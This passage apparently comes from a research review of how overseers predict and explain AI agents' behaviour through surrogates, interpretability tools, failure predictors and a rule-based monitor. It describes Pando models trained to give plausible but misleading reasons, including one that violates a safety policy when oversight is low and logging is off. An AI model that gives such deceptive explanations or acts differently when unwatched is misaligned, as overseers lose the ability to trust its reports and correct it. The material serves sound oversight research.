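To test whether a surrogate has captured a model's reasons, researchers need a model whose reasons they already know. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) made 720 such models by training copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, on 100,000 examples each to follow different hidden rules. They kept only models that followed their rule on more than 95% of new inputs. Each input has ten fields, five with two possible values and five numeric, and the model answers yes or no. Each rule is a decision tree that checks between one and four of the fields. The scenarios are buying a car, choosing a film and violating a safety policy.

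A third of the models learned to give their true rule as the reason for each answer. Another third learned to give a false reason, taken from a second tree that uses none of the same fields. The rest were not trained to explain their answers.

In one example from the safety scenario, the input describes a deployed system on turn 12 of a conversation, five minutes after the last request. The user is unauthorised and has a trust score of 22 out of 100. The request scores 85 for complexity and 90 for risk. Tools are enabled, oversight is low and logging is off. The hidden rule uses only oversight, logging and risk, and its answer here is to violate the policy. The faithful explanation is that oversight is low, logging is off and risk is above 70. The misleading explanation is that the user is unauthorised, complexity is above 80 and the trust score is below 50.

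Every statement in the misleading explanation is true of this input, so an overseer who checked it against the record would find nothing wrong. It is also more reassuring than the other explanation, because it suggests that the model misbehaves only with unauthorised users. An overseer who believed it might watch those users closely and miss the same violation when the user is authorised. Changing the user to "authorised" and running the model again would show that the answer stays the same.

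In the experiment, an investigator model, GPT-5.1, sees ten inputs with the fine-tuned model's answers and has to work out the rule and write it in plain English. GPT-4.1 then applies that rule to 90 new inputs. The score is the share of GPT-4.1's answers that match the fine-tuned model's, so it measures fidelity.

Zhong and colleagues then tested whether extra information helps. In one version, the investigator also gets the model's own explanation, obtained by starting the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because". In others, it gets the output of a tool that reads the model's internal calculations. Gradients measure how much a small change to each part of the input would push the model towards yes or no, and relevance patching refines this idea. The logit lens translates the model's intermediate layers into words. Sparse autoencoders split its internal activity into features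 with text labels, and circuit tracing maps how such features influence one another.

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation training | Faithful explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
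| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Vote among decision trees (no language model) | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Asking the model worked better than any tool when its explanations were faithful, but the investigator did slightly worse with misleading explanations than with none. The two gradient-based methods added about 3 to 5 percentage points when explanations were absent or misleading. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable gain in any condition.

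For comparison, the last row of the table shows the result of a program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict any of the ten examples, and takes a vote among the rest. The program has no access to the model's internals, but it did about as well as plain gradients because its designers built in the fact that the rule was a tree. Overseers of real agents rarely know the form of the rule in advance.

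The task also gets harder quickly as the rule uses more fields, which the averages don't show. Without explanation training, the ten examples alone gave 94.4% when the rule had one field but 57.2% when it had four, where a coin toss would give about 50%. Relevance patching raised the four-field figure only to 60.8%. The method was better at finding which fields mattered. In the four-field rules, 81% of the fields the investigator named with the method were correct, against 50% without it. But the investigator still found fewer than half of the fields and often got the exact cut-off values wrong.

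A recovered rule can also be partly right. One model's hidden rule for buying a car used colour, horsepower and drivetrain. The investigator concluded that the model would buy a car only if it was white and had front-wheel drive. This rule, which left out horsepower, matched 75% of the new answers. Relevance patching had ranked horsepower second in importance, but the investigator had been told to start with one or two fields and add more only if needed, and the two-field rule already fitted most of the examples. This was the best investigator that an AI coding agent found in 78 attempts over about 25 hours, and on average it beat plain relevance patching by only 1 to 2 points.

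Zhong and colleagues attributed the difference between the tools to what drives their scores. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores but only about 2% in logit-lens scores, which depended far more on the particular field. Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. A feature labelled "BMW" is active whenever the input mentions a BMW, whether or not the brand affects the decision.

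They also proved a limit on how much any tool can add:

gain in the best achievable accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

Here, I is the information the tool's output gives about the model's answer beyond what the examples, the model's explanation and the new input provide. If the model has truthfully given its whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help. A fair test of an interpretability tool therefore compares it with what an investigator can learn by questioning the model and watching the same number of runs.

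Pando's models are small, their rules are artificial, and every relevant field is labelled in the input. The investigator also couldn't choose which inputs to see. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail under such easy conditions will probably fail under harder ones. This is plausible, but *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that the training method strongly affects how interpretable a planted behaviour is. Tools might therefore rank differently on behaviour a model learned in ordinary training.

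One way Pando is clearly easier than real life is that its input fields vary independently. A rule that relies on the wrong field therefore soon makes mistakes, and extra examples are a good substitute for looking inside the model. With only three examples, relevance patching added about 10 points where explanations were absent or misleading, and this advantage shrank with more examples. Where two settings nearly always change together, as in the logging example, extra examples help much less.

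### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Some surrogates are not much simpler than the model they stand in for. Researchers who can't look inside a commercial language model often study an open one, whose weights anyone can download, and hope their findings carry over. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues tested whether such findings carry over in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main test used BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages.

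For each of 3,270 questions, they measured the model's log-odds, log P(true) − log P(false), which reflects both its answer and its confidence. Prediction fidelity is the r² between two models' log-odds, the share of variation in one that a straight-line fit to the other explains. To study reasons, they deleted one sentence at a time from the prompt and recorded how much the log-odds changed. Attribution fidelity is the r² between two models' changes in log-odds.

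Suppose models A and B both give log-odds of 3. Deleting the passage's first sentence lowers A's log-odds to 0.5 but B's only to 2.9. Deleting the second sentence instead lowers A's to 2.8 and B's to 0.4. The models give the same answer with the same confidence, but they rely on different sentences.

Across the 55 pairs of models, median prediction fidelity was 0.72 and median attribution fidelity was 0.45. Every pair scored higher on prediction than on attribution. When the researchers deleted single words instead of sentences, attribution fidelity fell to 0.17. Random variation between runs explains very little of the shortfall, because even the noisiest pair could have reached 0.91.

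In an earlier abstract, *Surrogate Fidelity* concluded that prediction fidelity substantially overstates agreement on reasons. The later version is more cautious because the researchers also split the questions by correct answer. Capable models get most of these questions right, so their log-odds tend to be high when the correct answer is "true" and low when it is "false". This pattern alone produces a high r² between models. Suppose two models average +3 on the true questions and −3 on an equal number of false ones, and vary independently around those averages with a standard deviation of 1.5. Their r² is then 0.64 overall but zero within each group.

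| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Correct answer is "true" | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Correct answer is "false" | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| "True", and both models are right | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| "False", and both models are right | 0.20 | 0.51 |

Most of the gap disappears within each group. When both models are right, it reverses, and they agree more on which sentences matter than on how confident to be. Part of the reversal is an artefact, because keeping only correct answers narrows the range of log-odds, which lowers the r². Still, the overall prediction fidelity of 0.72 mostly reflects that both models tend to answer correctly, much as Shi and Assunção's difficulty score reached a high AUROC by separating hard tasks from easy ones.

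The evidence therefore doesn't show that models generally agree on answers more than on reasons. Still, an attribution fidelity of 0.45 is low. When an open model was the surrogate for a closed one, the median attribution fidelity was 0.40, so the open model's reasons explained well under half of the variation in the closed model's. Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate, because pairs that scored high on one measure nearly always scored high on the other (a rank correlation of 0.94).

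Similar internal activity is weak evidence that a surrogate shares a model's reasons. Attention scores, which indicate how much weight a model gives each part of its input, were nearly the same across the open models, with a median r² of 0.90. Yet they explained less than 1% of the variation in how deleting a sentence changed another model's log-odds, and only about 20% of the variation in the size of that change.

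Chlenski and colleagues also looked for the questions on which a surrogate's reasons can be trusted, using Qwen 2.5-14B as the surrogate for GPT-4o. On the third of questions where Qwen's answer depended most on a single sentence, the two models had the same most influential sentence 82% of the time. Picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question matched GPT-4o's most influential sentence 63% of the time. On the remaining questions, Qwen and GPT-4o matched only 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not predict when they would match.

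The results for mistakes are less encouraging. Chlenski and colleagues compared Qwen with GPT-4o and five other models that they could reach only through an online service. Even on the favourable third of questions, when one of these models was wrong and Qwen was right, the two models' top sentences matched only 40% to 49% of the time, compared with 66% to 80% when Qwen made the same mistake. An overseer who relies on a surrogate will therefore have the most trouble understanding the mistakes it doesn't share.

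Agreement on answers can be misleading even within one model. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared the reasoning that language models write out when asked the same question in different languages. In all 21 language pairs, the same correct answer could come with different steps, or with the same steps in a different order.

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2026) reports better results for cheap language models that explain expensive ones, with explanations reaching over 90% fidelity at 9.5% of the cost. However, the method applies the cheap model's explanations only after a statistical check that the two models behave alike around the cases in question. This is consistent with Chlenski and colleagues' advice to measure a surrogate's validity for the kind of claim it will support.

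Their own measures would be hard to apply to most agents. The measures work on questions with a fixed set of answers, but an agent can write any command. They also require log-probabilities, which users cannot get from the Claude and GPT-5 families.

### Copying the agent or getting the task right

An overseer may want a surrogate to show what an agent will do, or whether what it does will be right. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, argues that one surrogate can't fully serve both purposes. Where the agent makes a mistake, the surrogate can either copy it, which improves fidelity, or correct it, which improves accuracy on the task. If the agent will stay in use, the surrogate should copy the mistake, because a surrogate that performs better than the agent would hide the agent's weaknesses.

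Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows that a surrogate can match a model's predictions closely but predict actual outcomes much less accurately than the model does. A neural network explained 87% of the variation in people's medical insurance costs, and a linear regression fitted directly to the costs explained 78%. A linear surrogate fitted to the network's predictions explained 92% of the variation in those predictions but only 67% of the variation in actual costs, less than the ordinary regression did.

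The size of that shortfall is odd. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits to the same data, the drop from 78% to 67% would mean that a linear correction could remove 11 of the 13 percentage points that the network left unexplained. A well-trained network should not leave room for such an easy improvement, so the shortfall may reflect a flaw in this network more than a general property of surrogates.

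Eshbaugh's experiment with California house prices is more relevant to oversight because it includes tests on incomes outside the network's training range. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict the prices using only the middle 80% of the income range, fitted a linear surrogate to the network, and tested both models within that range and at the two extremes.

| Income range | Fidelity (R²) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
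|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Fidelity was about the same in the middle and at the top, but the network's error was nearly 80% larger at the top. The surrogate was clearly worse than the network in the middle but slightly better at the top. Someone monitoring only fidelity would have missed both changes. Similarly, when an agent meets a new type of task, the surrogate could predict its actions as well as before even though more of those actions are mistakes.

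Fidelity also depends on the cases used to measure it. Bewley distinguishes fidelity in the situations an agent usually meets from fidelity in situations of special interest, such as those with serious consequences. The surrogate in the logging example scores 98% on the first measure but zero on the 20 runs where oversight and logging differ.

### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, would avoid such surrogates altogether. A black box is a model whose calculations are secret or too complicated for a person to follow. Rudin argues that explaining black boxes, instead of building models that people can understand, perpetuates bad practice and could do catastrophic harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever need a black box, and that most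 people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable alternative.

Pando's models illustrate the objection. Each uses about two billion parameters to apply a rule with at most four fields, so anyone who recovered the rule exactly would do better to use it and retire the model. But an inexact rule is risky to rely on. The car-buying rule that omitted horsepower was wrong about one new case in four, and nothing in the rule showed which ones.

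However, overseers often can't choose the agent. Their employer may have bought it from a company that doesn't reveal how it works, and many tasks have no interpretable alternative. A state machine can predict that a coding agent will make an edit next, but it can't write the edit. Bewley treats building an interpretable replacement and interpreting an existing agent as separate projects, each worth doing, and these overseers can only interpret the agent they have. Developers have more influence because they can train an agent to be more or less predictable to a surrogate, as Shymanski and Sen did in *SARL* (2026), whereas nobody can do this to a patient.

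Rudin's argument is much stronger for the parts of the system that overseers do control. They can insist on an interpretable monitor even when the agent is a black box, and Chen and colleagues' seven rules show that such a monitor can be short enough to read in a minute. They can also take some narrow decisions away from the agent. If a company can write down when a payment needs a manager's approval, it should use that rule instead of letting an agent decide and building a surrogate to explain the agent's decisions.

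## Surrogates put in place of language-model agents in a running population

Surrogates that replace language-model agents can greatly reduce the computation needed for large simulations. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (Niu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one simulation of 200 traders over 102 days took 203,100 calls to a language model. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) describes replacements with twelve fitted numbers per agent, meant to let a laptop simulate a whole society.

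Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, built three surrogates of this kind and set them four tests of increasing difficulty, but only one reached the last test.

### Seventeen agents on a circle

Each agent has a position on a circle. At every step, a language model (GPT-5.4 mini in the surrogate work) reads a description of where the other 16 agents are relative to this one. It then chooses to advance, stay or retard, which means move back. All the agents move at once:

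new position = old position + ω + K × action

The action is +1, 0 or −1. K sets how far an action moves the agent, for example 0.15 radians (about 9 degrees). The constant ω is a small drift that differs between agents. The language model has no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt contains neither K nor an instruction to line up. A run of 100 steps takes 1,700 calls.

Alignment is the length of the average of 17 arrows, each of length 1 and pointing from the centre to one agent. It is 1 when all the agents are at the same point and close to 0 when they are evenly spread. A population counts as aligned at 0.9 or above.

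Ezaki and colleagues described the same positions in three ways. The "moments" description gives six numbers that summarise the overall pattern. The "centres" and "intervals" descriptions list the share of agents in each of 24 equal bins, labelled by midpoint and by edges respectively. With six starting arrangements at each of two positive values of K, all 12 populations aligned under the moments description and none aligned under either list of bins. The wording changed the agents' behaviour so much that each description needed its own surrogate.

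### What the surrogate predicts

The surrogates take numbers as input, not text. The moments surrogate takes 15 numbers that describe how the other agents are arranged, such as how many there are and how evenly they split into opposite groups. The other two also take the 24 bin shares. Each surrogate outputs the probabilities that the language model will retard, stay or advance.

To train them, Ezaki and colleagues showed the language model each arrangement many times and counted its choices. They then fitted the surrogates to minimise the log loss, which is the average of −ln(predicted probability of the action chosen) over all the calls. Suppose the language model advances on 18 of 24 calls and stays on the other 6. A surrogate that gave advancing a probability of 0.70 and staying 0.25 would have a loss of

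−(18 × ln 0.70 + 6 × ln 0.25) / 24 = 0.61

The lowest possible loss here is 0.56, which the surrogate would get by predicting exactly 0.75 and 0.25. A baseline predicts the average response for a given number of other agents and ignores where they are.

### Tests on constructed arrangements

The first test checks stability across batches of data. Ezaki and colleagues measured each arrangement in two separate batches of calls, fitted the surrogate to one batch and predicted the other, then used the results to choose the type of surrogate. Because both batches contain the same arrangements, a surrogate that had only memorised the first batch could pass, but it would be no help with a new arrangement.

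In the second test, the researchers held out whole arrangements, keeping both batches of each arrangement together. All three surrogates met their criteria, but the criteria differed. The centres and intervals surrogates had to beat the baseline on log loss. The researchers judged the moments surrogate by other measures and do not report a margin over the baseline for it.

Passing the second test doesn't guarantee passing the third, because the held-out arrangements came from the same catalogue as the training data. The researchers had built most of that catalogue from patterns such as a single cluster or two opposed groups. A live population can move into arrangements that the catalogue doesn't include.

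### Coverage of what a live population generates

The third test is whether the training data cover the arrangements a population produces. For each arrangement, Ezaki and colleagues found the 16 most similar training examples with the same number of other agents, and applied three checks.

One check is whether the nearest training example is close enough. The distance is roughly how far the agents would have to shift around the circle to turn one arrangement into the other. The limit is 0.35, which is lenient because the scale only goes up to 0.5. A tight cluster of agents could be 75 degrees from the nearest training example and still count as covered.

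Another check measures how much the language model's action probabilities differ across the 16 examples. For each of the 120 possible pairs, the researchers computed the total-variation distance between the two sets of probabilities, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The arrangement fails if the average distance is 0.35 or more. If the language model always advanced on 12 of the examples and always stayed on the other 4, then 48 of the pairs would have a distance of 1 and the rest 0. The average would be 0.40, so the arrangement would fail. With a split of 13 and 3, the average would be 0.325, and it would pass.

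The remaining check looks for arrangements where the language model tends to stay although it moved on most of the similar training examples.

The centres surrogate failed on all 36 population-like arrangements in its test. Among arrangements with 16 other agents, the ranking of the models reversed between the held-out constructed arrangements and the population-like ones. The baseline that ignored positions went from the worst predictor to the best.

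For the intervals surrogate, the researchers checked 1,430 arrangements with 16 other agents, and 5.3% passed. In 64.4% the similar examples disagreed too much, and in 30.3% the language model had mostly moved on examples similar to ones where it stayed. Every arrangement had an exact match in the training data, so none could fail the distance check. Including those with eight other agents, there were 1,512 arrangements, exactly twice the number of distinct ones in the training data. The researchers had measured each distinct arrangement in two batches, so they seem to have compared the training examples with one another. The result shows that the surrogate's own data were inconsistent, but it is weak evidence about what a live population would generate. Ezaki and colleagues list possible causes, including missing inputs, too few calls and changes to the language model, and say they can't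 tell which is responsible.

The researchers stopped work on both surrogates at this point, following rules they had set beforehand in their own records but not in a public registry. Stopping early saves money, since the final test of the moments surrogate took 55,600 calls. But nobody has run a surrogate in a live population after it failed the coverage test, so it is unknown how well the test predicts failure there.

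### The error that replay exposed

The moments surrogate had seemed accurate on constructed arrangements. Ezaki and colleagues then presented arrangements from live populations to the language model again, a method they call replay. On 30 of these arrangements, the language model never stayed, but the surrogate gave staying a probability of about 13%.

The error probably came from averaging over dissimilar cases. The language model nearly always stays when the other agents form two equal and opposite groups. With 16 other agents, it moved on only 2% to 6% of calls when they were split 8–8, but on 99% when they were split 9–7. The first version of the surrogate based its predictions on up to 32 similar training examples, so examples with an exact balance could make it predict staying too often for unbalanced arrangements.

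In the second version, the researchers used one predictor for arrangements that are almost perfectly balanced and another for everything else, which used only the six most similar examples. The predicted probability of staying on the 30 arrangements fell to about 3%.

### How small errors grow in a closed loop

A surrogate that covers the right situations and makes few errors can still fail the fourth test, in which it replaces the language model in a live run, because its own actions then determine what inputs it receives next.

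Suppose an agent has two possible actions and always repeats its previous one. A surrogate also copies the previous action, but switches to the other one on 1% of steps. On a recorded run of 100 steps, each prediction starts from the agent's actual previous action, so the surrogate makes one mistake on average. In a closed loop, the surrogate copies its own previous action, so after its first switch it stays wrong until it switches again. The chance of being wrong at step t is (1 − 0.98^t) / 2, which is 1% at the first step, 9% at the tenth and 43% at the hundredth. The expected total is 0.5 mistakes in 10 steps and 28.7 in 100.

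Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the formula for this total in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They also state the general result, which they credit to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, that a predictor with an error rate of ε on recorded inputs can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps of acting on its own.

Their remedy, DAgger, runs the surrogate, records the situations it reaches, and queries the original agent for what it would have done in each. The answers go into the training data, and the process repeats. Mistakes then grow roughly in proportion to T. A human expert would be slow to answer thousands of these queries, but a language model can answer them for the price of the calls. The replay by Ezaki and colleagues was a partial version of this procedure, since their arrangements came from populations run by the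 language model and not by the surrogate.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a surrogate trained with log loss on complete runs can avoid errors that grow with the square of the run's length. The proof requires that the original always acts the same way in the same situation, that it follows one rule at every step, and that the surrogate can represent that rule exactly. The moments surrogate uses log loss, but it was trained mostly on constructed arrangements rather than complete runs. The language model's choices are also partly random, and 15 numbers may not be enough to represent the model's rule.

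Niu and colleagues found that their trading surrogate was less accurate when its inputs included its own earlier outputs from the same day instead of the recorded history. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on buying and on selling, fell from 0.835 to 0.778. Training it partly on its own outputs made the drop smaller.

Some of the apparent loss in such a test can come from randomness in the agent. Niu and colleagues had the language model make the first decision of each trading day again, and compared the new decisions with the recorded ones. Balanced accuracy was 0.937 when the language model kept its recorded analysis of the market and 0.786 when it wrote a new one, a drop of 15 points. The surrogate scored 0.910 with the recorded analysis and 0.725 with its own, a drop of 18 points.

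Tests on recorded inputs are still useful for deciding what to test live. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared the scores of eight self-driving systems on recorded drives with their scores when they controlled a simulated car. The rank correlation was 0.90, but systems that put safety far ahead of progress did well on the recordings and then lost points in the simulator for driving slowly or running out of time.

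### The test on 44 new runs

Ezaki and colleagues froze the second version of the moments surrogate before comparing it with 44 new runs by the language model. The new runs used positive and negative values of K that had not appeared before, and populations of 9 or 17 agents. Both versions of the surrogate started from the same positions as the language model and then generated their own runs.

| Outcome | Average reduction in error from version 1 to version 2 | 95% interval |
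|---|---|---|
| Share of steps on which agents moved | 0.057 | 0.035 to 0.080 |
| Share of steps on which agents stayed | 0.061 | 0.037 to 0.084 |
| Final alignment | 0.013 | 0.004 to 0.023 |

The first two rows measure nearly the same thing, because an agent that does not move has stayed. The improvement in final alignment was small, and the second version did not improve every outcome in every condition. Beating a version with a known fault does not show that a surrogate is good enough to replace the agents. *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* recommends fixing an acceptable error in advance and comparing the surrogate with simple baselines, such as assuming that nothing changes.

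Its results show why baselines are needed. The agents in that study repeatedly stated whether they agreed with a statement after learning what their neighbours thought. Giving the surrogate the neighbours' opinions improved its prediction of an agent's next opinion in all 16 settings, but did not always improve its forecast of the group. In one setting, chosen because the reversal was so clear, this information reduced the log loss from 0.183 to 0.145 but increased the error in the group's average opinion from 0.42 to 0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1. A surrogate that ignored the other agents completely had the worst log loss, 0.224, but a group error of only 0.17.

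The study also gives a reason to freeze a surrogate before the final test. At first, adding two earlier rounds of opinions seemed to make group forecasts worse for one language model, Gemma, and better for another, Qwen. Both effects remained statistically significant after a correction for 24 comparisons. Igor Itkin, who ran the study, then froze the surrogates and the analysis before collecting responses to 24 new statements. The new data confirmed neither effect for forecasts that started from the initial opinions. If he had adjusted the surrogates after seeing the new responses, he could not have told whether the original findings held up.

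### Transportability in two senses

Ezaki and colleagues call success in the fourth test "transportability", but in medicine the word concerns a change of setting or population. *Assessment of reproducibility of cancer survival risk predictions across medical centers* quotes definitions by Justice and colleagues under which accuracy on new patients from the same population is only "reproducibility".

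When a medical model moves to another hospital, the patients change but the model still receives measurements of real people. For the moments surrogate, the language model, prompt and simulator stayed the same, but the surrogate had to generate its own inputs. A surrogate could pass one of these tests and fail the other. The new values of K and the smaller populations also tested transport in the medical sense, to a small extent. The second test, on held-out arrangements, resembles what doctors call reproducibility. The coverage test has no counterpart among the stages for clinical rules, though a hospital does something similar when it compares its case mix with that of the patients used to build a model.

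The moments surrogate would almost certainly fail to predict a different language model. At the higher positive value of K, GPT populations aligned in all six runs with moments and in none with either list of bins. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the results were exactly the opposite, so a surrogate that predicted GPT perfectly would be wrong about Claude.

Even rewording the prompt could make the surrogate inaccurate. When Ezaki and colleagues put the same six numbers in a table, GPT's action probabilities shifted by an average total-variation distance of 0.145, about twice the variation between repeated batches. Adding irrelevant text to the original prompt shifted them by 0.414. The surrogate's predictions would not change in either case, because its only inputs are numbers about the arrangement. An overseer would therefore have to test the surrogate again whenever the prompt changes.

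The surrogate work covers one language model on a toy task with three possible actions, no memory and no goal. The 44 runs covered only 11 combinations of conditions, and the experiments comparing descriptions used just six starting arrangements for each value of K. The same order of tests could be used for other agents, because each test checks something the previous one does not, but the thresholds could not simply be carried over. Coverage would be especially hard to measure for a coding agent, because its situation includes a long trace and the contents of many files, and there is no obvious equivalent of counting agents in 24 bins.

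## Failure predictors applied to other agents and later versions

Overseers most need a failure predictor for an agent they don't yet know well, such as a new model or one that its developer has just updated. But the predictor wasn't trained on any of that agent's runs. It may still rank the runs by risk of failure in roughly the right order but get the probabilities wrong, as the hospital models did when they drifted. Those errors matter to an overseer who stops a run when its predicted probability of failure passes a fixed threshold.

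### Leaving one agent out

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to make benchmarks cheaper by stopping each run once its result is predictable. One model estimates the chance that the run will succeed and another the chance that it will fail. As soon as either estimate is high enough, the system stops the run and records the predicted result.

To test the predictor on unfamiliar agents, the researchers used leave-one-agent-out testing: they trained and calibrated it on every agent but one, applied it unchanged to the one left out, and repeated this for each agent in turn. They did this with 16 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks. The system stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted 95% of those correctly. Each agent's measured success rate changed by only 1.1 percentage points on average.

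That average can hide serious errors. A false success and a false failure cancel out in a success rate, but an overseer who acted on both predictions would make two mistakes. A large error on one agent can also go unnoticed when the errors on the others are small.

In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) therefore looked at each agent separately, using a predictor of the same design and 4,989 runs by ten agents. The predictor stopped a run when it was at least 95% confident. Cao's signed gap is the predictor's average confidence at that point minus its accuracy, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

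| Agent left out | Prediction | Runs stopped | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, pooled | Success | 2,465 | 97% | 95% | 0.019 |
| GPT-5 mini | Success | 235 | 97% | 78% | 0.186 |
| All ten, pooled | Failure | 357 | 96% | 85% | 0.106 |
| All except Gemini 3 Pro | Failure | 332 | 96% | 92% | 0.042 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Failure | 61 | 97% | 85% | 0.115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Failure | 41 | 96% | 85% | 0.111 |

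GPT-5 mini accounts for 51 of the 132 runs that the predictor wrongly declared successful. Recording those predictions as results would raise GPT-5 mini's success rate by about 10 points, minus the effect of any successful runs wrongly predicted to fail. Gemini 3 Pro needs separate treatment because it is recorded as succeeding on every task, which is more likely to be a fault in the records than a perfect agent. All 25 of its predicted failures therefore count as wrong, which makes failure predictions look much less accurate when the agents are pooled.

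Success predictions tended to be less reliable for weaker agents, and failure predictions less reliable for stronger ones. The second pattern is a problem for overseers, who mostly want to predict failures, because an updated agent is usually stronger than the agents the predictor learned from.

Differences in success rates explain only part of the problem. Cao corrected for them with the kind of intercept update that hospitals use. If the training agents succeed on 60% of tasks and the new agent on 75%, the update lowers 95% confidence in failure to about 90%. After this correction, the gap was still 0.142 for GPT-5 mini, 0.111 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.105 for Claude Opus 4.6. The pooled gap for failure predictions fell from 0.106 to 0.042, but the uncorrected gap is also 0.042 when Gemini 3 Pro is left out. Cao also used each new agent's true success rate, which an overseer wouldn't know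 in advance.

The remaining gaps suggest that the same behaviour means different things in different agents. This problem persisted even between successive versions of a model, when Cao took a predictor trained on runs by Claude Opus 4.5 and tested it on Claude Opus 4.6.

All ten agents attempted the same 500 tasks, and the predictor reads the task description, so it could learn from the other agents' results which tasks are hard. The audit is therefore an external validation for new agents but not for new tasks, where the predictor would probably do worse.

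### How widespread the errors are

The first audit used a different predictor for each agent, trained on the other nine. To remove that difference, Cao left out each of the 45 possible pairs of agents in turn, trained a single predictor on the remaining eight, and applied it to both agents in the pair. Cao decided beforehand to count transfer errors as varying broadly between agents if the median difference between the two agents' gaps was at least 0.05 and the lower end of its interval was above 0.03.

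Neither kind of prediction met the criterion. The median difference was 0.018 for success predictions and 0.039 for failure predictions. However, two errors persisted whichever agent was the partner. GPT-5 mini's gap on success predictions had a median of 0.138 and was positive in all nine pairings. Claude Opus 4.6's gap on failure predictions had a median of 0.111 and was positive in all eight pairings with enough data. Raising the confidence threshold from 90% to 97.5% widened GPT-5 mini's gap from 0.113 to 0.170.

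Cao reasonably concludes that the errors are concentrated in a few agents, but the median difference between pairs of agents is a poor test of whether an overseer should worry. If three agents had the same large error and the other seven had none, only 21 of the 45 pairs would differ, so the median difference would be zero. In the first audit, three of the nine agents with usable data had a gap above 0.10 for one kind of prediction, even after the correction. An overseer can't tell in advance whether a new agent will have a gap that large.

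Cao then repeated the audit on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, with 29 models. The predictor never reached the confidence needed to classify a GPT-5 mini run as successful, so the audit could not test whether that error recurred. For Claude Opus 4.6, it predicted 45 failures, and 80% of those predictions were correct. The corrected gap was 0.062, but the interval ran from −0.109 to 0.256, which is compatible with no error or with one twice as large as before. More encouragingly, the median size of the gap on failure predictions was only 0.010 across the 27 models with enough data.

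Training each agent to predict its own failure can avoid the need to move a predictor between agents. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small Qwen model to state at each step how confident it was of finishing a household task in a text-based simulation. Training reduced its expected calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the method. Much of the improvement came from the model learning how rarely it succeeded. Only 5.7% of its steps belonged to successful runs, and its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%. A success rate learned this way goes out of date when the agent improves, so the next version would still need a new check.

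### A statistical guarantee and its assumption

Chen and colleagues took a different approach with the seven-rule monitor described at the start, proving limits on its errors. Their method is called LeBet, short for "Learn then Bet". Each rule consists of one or more conditions that must all hold, and the monitor counts a step against the agent if any rule holds (an "OR of ANDs"). The formula for updating its score can be rearranged as

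new score = old score × [1 + b(X − p)], where b = (e^λ − 1) / (1 − p + p·e^λ) ≈ 0.298

As before, X is 1 if a rule holds and 0 if none does, and p is 0.78. The score is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets at every step that a rule will hold. The money grows by 0.298 × 0.22 = 6.6% when one does and shrinks by 0.298 × 0.78 = 23.2% when none does. If a rule holds with probability 78%, the expected gain is 0.78 × 6.6% − 0.22 × 23.2%, which is zero apart from rounding. If the probability never exceeds 78%, the gambler can't expect to profit, and the chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100, which is why the monitor stops a run at that score.

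Chen and colleagues derived the 78% figure from the training runs, as the midpoint between 68% and 88%. From step 50 onwards, the share of steps on which a rule held stayed at or below 68% in 31 of the 34 successful runs and at or above 88% in 59 of the 146 failed ones.

Here is the score for a run that fixed a fault in SymPy, a mathematics library:

| Steps | Steps on which a rule held | Calculation | Score at the end |
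|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | All | 1.0655^40 | 12.65 |
| 41 | None | 12.65 × 0.768 | 9.71 |
| 42 to 58 | None | 9.71 × 0.768^17 | 0.11 |
| 59 | All | 0.11 × 1.065 | 0.12 |

Near the end of the first 40 steps, the only rule that held was that the agent had made fewer than three edits by eight steps earlier. If the agent had waited until step 66 to make its third edit, the monitor would have stopped this successful run at step 73.

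Some agents do edit that sparingly. Shi and colleagues describe a successful 45-step run in which the agent changed the source code only once, correcting a single line at step 23. An agent that worked like this on longer tasks could trigger the rule at every step, and the monitor would stop it even if it was doing well.

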